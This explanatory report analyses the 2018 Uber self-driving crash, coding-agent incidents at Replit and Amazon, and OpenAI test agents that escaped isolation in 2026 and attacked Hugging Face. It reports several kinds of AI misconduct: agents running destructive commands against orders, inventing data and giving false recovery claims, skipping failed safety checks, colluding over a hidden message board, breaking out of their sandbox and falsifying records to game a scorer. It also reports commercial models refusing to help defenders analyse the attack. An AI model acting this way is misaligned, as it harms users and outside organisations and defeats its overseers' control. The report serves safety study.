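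An alert at the start of the delay would also have come too late for Vasquez. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had warned her that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A useful alert would have had to sound while the software was still switching between classes, or when Vasquez took her eyes off the road. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds and reports the lapse to a supervisor.

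### The missing safeguards

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. Uber said this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to Fortune's (2018) report on the preliminary findings. Uber and Volvo later told investigators that the braking was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

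Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing. Its factory braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But a British testing firm, Thatcham Research, recreated the situation with a real car and a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, so the factory braking could stay on.

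The second missing safeguard was another person in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person in each test car watched the road while another used a laptop to note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television.

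Uber could also have checked on its drivers, because each car had a camera facing the driver. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched hers before the crash.

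### Wrong assumptions or different priorities?

Uber's design depended on one driver to keep watching a car that rarely needed help. Like Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction times, this expectation let the designers treat a dangerous fault as something a person would correct. Research had already shown that people monitor automation badly, especially when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the drivers' job would be.

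This was an assumption mismatch. If the designers had known that Vasquez was watching a programme and that the software could not track a jaywalker, they would surely not have let the car drive itself at 45 mph after dark. The delay was part of the same mismatch, because it was acceptable only if an attentive driver was ready to act during it.

Uber's priorities help explain why nobody corrected the assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, although it usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. During the same period it removed the second person from the cars. It had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The company had evidence that some drivers were not watching the road, and it chose to run more cars with less supervision.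 This was a value mismatch between Uber and the people who used the roads where it tested, who had no say in the choice.

The wrong assumptions explain most of what happened in the last six seconds, and Uber's priorities explain the lack of a backup. There is no evidence that anyone at Uber knowingly accepted a high risk of killing a pedestrian, but the speed of the repairs still counts against the company. Within nine months it had restored the factory braking and the second person in the car, and removed the delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

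Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and should not be called an accident. It was not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense. Several features, including the resets, the delay and the missing factory braking, combined in a way nobody seems to have foreseen. But putting a second person in the car or regularly checking the recordings would have been ordinary precautions.

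### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this comparison to describe how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over an automated system. According to a summary of the idea from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

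Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. By then Uber had agreed to sell its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

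The case for holding Vasquez responsible is strong. Elish's idea concerns people with limited control, but Vasquez could have braked or steered at any moment. She had three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had not. The programme was already playing when the car left the depot, so her attention did not merely drift after a long, dull shift.

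The law journal article raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The question is fair for the alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact, but Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road without waiting for alerts. A better defence is that Uber had given her a task people are known to do badly, and then removed the colleague, the factory braking and the supervision that might have compensated.

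The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor management of risk, weak oversight by the state of Arizona, and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. The human-factors website Visual Expert objects that this gave too little weight to the software, which took more than four seconds to recognise the danger and was designed to wait another second after that.

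Vasquez therefore deserved some of the blame, and blaming her was not the kind of mistake Elish describes. Elish's term fits the company's position better. A prosecutor has to prove a specific offence, and poor safety management may not be one. As a result, the criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's conduct that evening, and no one was convicted for the decisions that had left the car dependent on her.

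### Dobbe's lessons for AI

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue that changing an operator's surroundings works better than demanding better behaviour. The chapter applies to AI seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who criticised Perrow's theory. One lesson is that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to save money, and that managers can watch for this. Uber's move from two people in the car to one is an example of such drift.

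Dobbe draws a lesson from Tempe about "mental models", the pictures of a system that people use to decide what to do. Designers form theirs while planning the system, whereas operators form theirs from experience and often find sensible reasons to depart from the official procedure. These models diverge unless somebody compares and updates them.

Uber's designers expected drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, as the procedure required. After 73 trips, Vasquez probably believed the car could manage by itself. Nothing in the car corrected either belief. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but the car gave no sign that the software was changing its classification of an object ahead. The designers also didn't receive regular reports of what drivers were doing.

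Dobbe doubts that stricter procedures or checklists are enough, and recommends three of Leveson's design principles instead:

- *Redundant paths.* A single error should not prevent the operator from keeping the system safe. The second person and the factory braking had provided other ways to avoid a crash.
- *Incremental control.* Operators need enough time and feedback to act, in small steps if possible. Slowing down slightly while the classification was unstable would have given both the software and the driver more time.
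- *Error tolerance.* Operators should be able to notice and correct their own mistakes before these do harm. A chime when the driver looks away serves this purpose.

These principles would have helped in Tempe. Comparing mental models is a remedy for assumption mismatches, but a company that wants more cars on the road with the same number of staff may understand the principles and still not pay to apply them. Dobbe partly addresses this problem with Leveson's lessons on management and culture, including the claim that "blame is the enemy of safety" because people who fear punishment hide what went wrong. Uber had asked its drivers to report their own violations and one another's, while treating phone use as grounds for dismissal, and nobody ever reported Vasquez.

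### Driverless cars by 2026

When the NTSB published its report in 2019, no company was selling a car that could drive itself without human supervision. By 2026, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities, including the Phoenix area, with nobody in the driver's seat. These cars have no safety driver to compensate for a delay in braking, although remote staff can still assist them.

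Oversight has changed less. The NTSB asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to require a safety report from every company testing self-driving cars and to evaluate each report. The reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California alone. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. This helps the agency find faults after a crash, but it does not involve checking a company's precautions before its cars go on the road.

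## AI coding agents with access to live systems, 2025 and 2026

AI coding agents can act before anyone has seen what they are about to do, so their users may not get a chance to intervene, unlike the safety driver in Tempe, who could have braked at any moment. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a declared freeze on changes. That December, according to the Financial Times, an Amazon agent caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services, though Amazon blames user error.

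### From suggestion to command

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and query databases. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Earlier assistants only suggested code, so a mistake had no effect until a person ran the code, and that person could read it first.

Suppose someone asks why an app shows no customers. If an AI assistant only suggests clearing and rebuilding the customer table, a programmer might notice that this would erase every customer record, but an agent with access to the live database can clear the table in under a second.

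Reviewing the finished code does not replace the missing check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code. The paper cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

### The deletion at Replit

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was using Replit to build an app by "vibe coding", which means describing software in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes the project using his posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports. He then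 complained that it had deleted his database.

Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when database queries came back empty. An AI system's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it.

The agent wrongly wrote that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit's rollback function could not restore them. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. According to LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

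The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team had not realised that the version of the app they were experimenting on shared a database with the live version. That shared database was a latent fault that the agent's destructive command triggered.

Several of the details rest on Lemkin's word alone:

| Claim | Support |
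|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data while working on the development version | Masad confirmed it |
| The two versions shared a database | SaaStr's account; Masad's promise to separate them fits |
| The agent wrongly ruled out a rollback | Lemkin's posts; Masad's remark about missing documents fits |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze and repeated the order | Lemkin's posts and screenshots |
| The agent invented data to hide bugs | Lemkin only |
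| The agent broke another freeze on 20 July | Lemkin only |

Masad wrote that Replit had heard the "code freeze" complaint "loud and clear", but this does not confirm what Lemkin had typed. SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze, while The Register quotes the same number just after a different complaint, about a database of 4,000 fictional people.

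The command deleted the data as soon as it ran, so the time margin for preventing the deletion was negative. The margin for preventing a permanent loss was much longer because a backup existed, and Lemkin recovered the data about a day after reporting the deletion. The agent's false answer could have led him to stop trying while recovery was still possible.

According to SaaStr, Masad announced within 72 hours that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases. The company would also improve rollback, make the agent consult its documentation, and add a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

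### The dispute over Amazon's outage

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times article by Rosner-Uddin (2026), made the Amazon case public. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the company gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

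Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said any other tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts are largely compatible, since Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro had deleted the environment. The misconfigured permissions made the deletion possible, but they do not show whether an engineer with the same permissions would have chosen it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, which leaves open whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the requests off. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their version either.

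Rosner-Uddin also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing cloud service. Sherwood News also quoted a spokesperson referring to "these brief events". Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". There was probably a second incident of some kind, but its effects remain unclear.

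In March 2026 Amazon described another case, in its retail business, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company said that only one of several recent outages had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting to discuss them. Even by Amazon's account, having an engineer decide whether to act on the AI tool's advice did not prevent the mistake.

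### Finishing the task or leaving things alone

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* helps to separate two ways an agent can do damage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on them, keeps an internal log of incidents. Some are honest mistakes that come from an assumption mismatch, for example when an agent treats a shared resource as a test copy.

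In the other kind, which Anthropic calls "overeager" behaviour, the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one example, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent retried it with a setting that skipped the check. In another, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's.

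An agent that skips a check it has just failed has information about the check, but its learned objective appears to favour finishing the task over leaving things untouched. That would make this a value mismatch in the limited sense that applies to AI models. Anthropic says it does not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, but an agent can cause this kind of harm while pursuing only the user's task.

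If Lemkin's account is right, the Replit deletion also looks like a value mismatch, since he had told the agent to change nothing. But his project had taken more than 100 hours, and the public accounts do not establish whether the instruction was still in the text the model was working from. If it was not, the agent lacked information, and the deletion may not have been a value mismatch.

The product company, which sits between the model's developer and the user, makes its own choices. Replit advertised to people with no programming skills, for whom one database was simpler than two. Lemkin wanted that simplicity but assumed the service also had the protections of ordinary software development. Amazon was both the product company and the user. It had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely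 foreseeable".

Neither the Replit deletion nor the December outage was a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense. A separate database would have prevented the deletion, and a second person's approval might well have prevented the outage.

### Separate databases and restricted permissions

Separating the databases removes the connection through which an agent's mistake can damage live data, so the protection does not depend on the agent following instructions. Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy. When a user publishes an update, Replit flags any database changes that could remove data and waits for approval. The user can first test these changes on a temporary copy.

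Separating the development and production databases adds work at each release and sometimes briefly interrupts the live app. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user found the separation "a little annoying" for an app that was changing quickly. Others suggested ways to connect the live app to the development database again. It is unclear from a few posts how many people do this, but reconnecting them restores the coupling behind Lemkin's loss.

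Permissions can limit an agent to the files, commands and services it needs, sometimes by confining it to an isolated "sandbox". Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its role had lacked permission to do so. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the wider network breaks the isolation.

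Many users avoid that work by granting broad permissions in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 almost half of active users of its command-line tool had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

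### How carefully people review requests

An approval step, like the confirmations that Bianchi and colleagues proposed, stops the agent until a person agrees. It can prevent any kind of action, but it uses the most human time. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and a developer needs 10 seconds to read each one properly:

200 × 10 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

The interruptions add to this, because the developer cannot start a long task and leave it running. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that having to click every 10 seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Of the 107 people who answered the survey questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in surveys,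 so the true figures may be worse.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving the agents' actions. About half of the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the study cannot show cause, but it gives little support to the idea that publicising accidents will make people more careful.

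Some approval requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. The study covered only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often approval works.

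Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because most testers approved the command even early in a session. But the testers may have been less careful than usual, because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose.

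Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because the study supported its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check by another AI model. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes for review, although the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway. In an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, the check missed 17%, usually because it misclassified something the user had said as permission.

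When the check blocks a command, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If an agent tried up to three different dangerous commands, and each had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.89³ ≈ 30%

The true figure should be lower, because Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block and similar commands are likely to fail for the same reason. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

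People seem to review some requests more critically than others. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of individual actions but 39% of the plans it presents. These rates don't directly measure how carefully users review, since most individual commands are harmless, but a plan gives the user more to disagree with. Wu and colleagues likewise found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands. Replit's publishing step applies the same idea. It asks for approval once, when the database changes are ready, and points out which changes could remove data.

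## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, whereas the agents at Replit and Amazon had damaged systems that their users had connected them to.

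Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

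The investigation was less independent than its title suggests. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the text. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was so much material that the investigators had AI models do much of the reading. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and describe their AI assistants as often unreliable.

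### The test and the attack

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must turn the weakness into a working attack. It proves that the attack works by retrieving a hidden piece of data. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so it ran this one without the safeguards in its products and let some agents work for much longer than customers' agents can. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

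OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July. Their isolation failed when they left messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software, and when they reached the internet through the same service. More than 50 agents were using the main message board within a few hours of its first message.

The agents first ran a command of their own on Hugging Face's machines on the afternoon of 11 July. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines, and they later downloaded four private collections of the company's code. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar test.

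Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July by cutting off the intruders. Many of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, when their runs ended for reasons the investigators could not establish.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI traced the message board to a training run on 12 May. An agent needed a file it could not get, so it left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and started leaving their own. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.

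On 27 June, security software raised an alarm because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents overloaded the service on 4 July and it went down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the weaknesses it had found, reported one of them to the software's developer and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

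The rebuild failed partly because OpenAI had repaired only one of two latent faults. The other was in the research model, which had learned to look for the message board and the route to the internet because both were available during its training. OpenAI later found that, over one of the training runs behind this model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and their unauthorised messages to one another became more serious.

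OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Perrow's point about hindsight applies to the alarm of 27 June, because an agent scanning a network is less alarming in a hacking test than elsewhere. His point is a weaker excuse after 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of an internal service.

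### How long the response took

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days after the attack began, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and by 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI had linked it to its own agents.

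For the time margin, the clock starts when the agents regained access to the internet on 8 July. Harm began about 3.2 days later, when Hugging Face's systems first gave up confidential information. OpenAI took 11.5 days to detect the agents' activity, then about 0.2 days to trace it and start shutting down the test:

3.2 − (11.5 + 0.2) = −8.5 days

Even this response depended partly on luck. The alarm on 19 July went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. While clearing up, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details that its agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its role in the attack because Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation,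 so it might eventually have identified the attacker.

Safeguards on commercial AI models slowed Hugging Face's defenders. Co-founder Thomas Wolf said the models refused to help analyse the attack because their safety limits treated the material as dangerous, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company tried several, then switched to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. The commercial models' developers had assumed that someone asking about an attack was likely to be planning one.

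Other breaches took much longer to become known. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

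| Case | Access began | What happened next | Days from first access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | 5 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI connected its agents to it on 20 July | 9 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The government learned of it on 10 September | 84 |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | 91 to 120 |

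A company may detect and stop a breach long before it tells anyone, so not all of these intervals are response latencies. But late disclosure can delay the victim's own response. Until somebody told the Australian government, it had no reason to check what the agents had seen or to block the route they had used to get in.

### What was coupled to what

Bianchi and colleagues had expected AI models to become more tightly coupled as products linked them together, but OpenAI's agents created such links themselves. OpenAI had run the agents in separate containers but gave them all access to the same software service, which was not designed to stop one user from seeing what another was doing.

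Once the agents were in contact, they could all use what any one of them discovered. On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them. The next morning the same agent found a way to make the company's servers return private data, and after another agent reproduced this, hundreds stopped other work to join in. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90% quickly took part.

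The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The investigators think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of these results alone. They also saw agents duplicate work and quarrel, and by 13 July the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

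The second link connected the test to the open internet. OpenAI had blocked direct access, but the software service could fetch material from outside, so every agent that could use the service was one step from the internet. OpenAI's staff knew that they had forbidden the agents to go online, but they had no reliable way to tell whether an agent had done so. The crew at Three Mile Island had a similar problem when they relied on an indirect sign that a relief valve was closed.

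Laboratories are also coupled through the firms they hire. One contractor, Irregular, was involved in incidents at Meta and Google. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described further incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. If a contractor uses similar test environments for several clients, one mistake can release several companies' models. But a shared contractor can also warn every client after the first incident, if its contracts allow it.

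### Trying to understand the scorer

OpenAI wanted to measure whether a model could exploit the weakness in each program. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without exploiting the weakness. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent much of their joint effort making a false success look genuine.

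Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI and Hugging Face both put more emphasis on the agents looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, since the agents already had the answers and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but actions alone could not show why an agent wanted a particular file.

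As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed. An assumption mismatch therefore led them to target Hugging Face, which they would have had little reason to do if they had known how OpenAI scored the test.

The agents that cheated would still have done so if they had known more about what OpenAI wanted. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because it would help the group. One other agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The cheating was therefore a value mismatch in the limited sense that applies to AI models. The agents' learned objective was apparently to get a passing score, whereas OpenAI wanted an honest measurement.

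The test itself made cheating more likely. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI thinks some of them may be impossible. These were 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore much more likely to come up there than one that some model had solved:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed more skilful falsification.

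There may also have been a value mismatch between OpenAI and the public. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's actions after it was warned only partly support this. It let the test continue on 27 June and resumed testing a day after the rebuild, which suggests it was reluctant to lose time. But it shut down the service on 5 July and repaired what it had found, and its staff may simply have thought the repair was sufficient.

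### Normal accident, misconfiguration or misalignment?

OpenAI's explanation comes close to describing a normal accident. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. Agents in separate tests affected one another through a service that the staff thought of only as a source of software, which is what Perrow calls interactive complexity. The attack also spread faster than anyone at OpenAI came to understand it.

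But "rare" is hard to defend when a test involves so many agents. Small risks add up across agents as they do across separate deployments of a model. If each of 30,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95%. One success may be enough if that agent can tell the others. Similar incidents elsewhere also make a freak combination less likely. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. The attack also does not meet Perrow's strict definition of a normal accident, because OpenAI had several warnings and ordinary caution would have kept the tests closed until the company understood those warnings.

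Others think the cause was ordinary misconfiguration. OpenAI gave agents broken tasks, connected them all to one service with a path to the internet, and had no automatic way to stop a test. It removed the service from this research environment on 20 July, and apparently could have done so on 5 July. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the flawed environment and poor oversight. Anthropic's breaches also happened in misconfigured tests.

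This explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why they then attacked another company. Correct settings might not have contained them, because the agents found weaknesses that the software's developer did not know about. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security.

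The remaining explanation is a failure of alignment, which OpenAI accepts in part. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. When a safeguard blocked the agents, they looked for another way, which a system with a random fault would not do. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded such behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing its code. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

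The agents had been told to hack in a test without the safeguards that might have restrained them, so the attack is weak evidence of how the same models behave in ordinary use. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it explored. The investigators found no sign of an aim beyond passing the test and helping other agents to pass. OpenAI had closed off access to the main model, so the investigators could not experiment on it to find out which conditions had mattered most.

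OpenAI reports from its own early experiments that the instructions and tools it uses in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it during ExploitGym. This seems to conflict with METR's 2025 finding, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, that telling a model not to cheat had a negligible effect. The results may differ because OpenAI changed more than the wording of an instruction. If the safeguards made each of the 30,000 agents 100 times less likely to find a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall to about 3% for one test, but would still be about 78% over 50 tests of the same size.

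Misalignment best explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and misconfiguration best explains why they were able to. Either problem alone would probably have done much less harm. If the agents had given up on impossible tasks, they would have had no reason to use the route to the internet. Without that route, they could have cheated only inside OpenAI. The "normal accident" explanation adds the unforeseen link between agents as a cause, but it fits the first message in May better than the attack two months later.

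### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

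OpenAI is also extending its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to training and testing. The monitoring had mostly covered coding agents inside the company. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

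OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If staff had then taken half an hour to decide and half an hour to shut down the test, the time margin would have been positive:

24 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 23 hours

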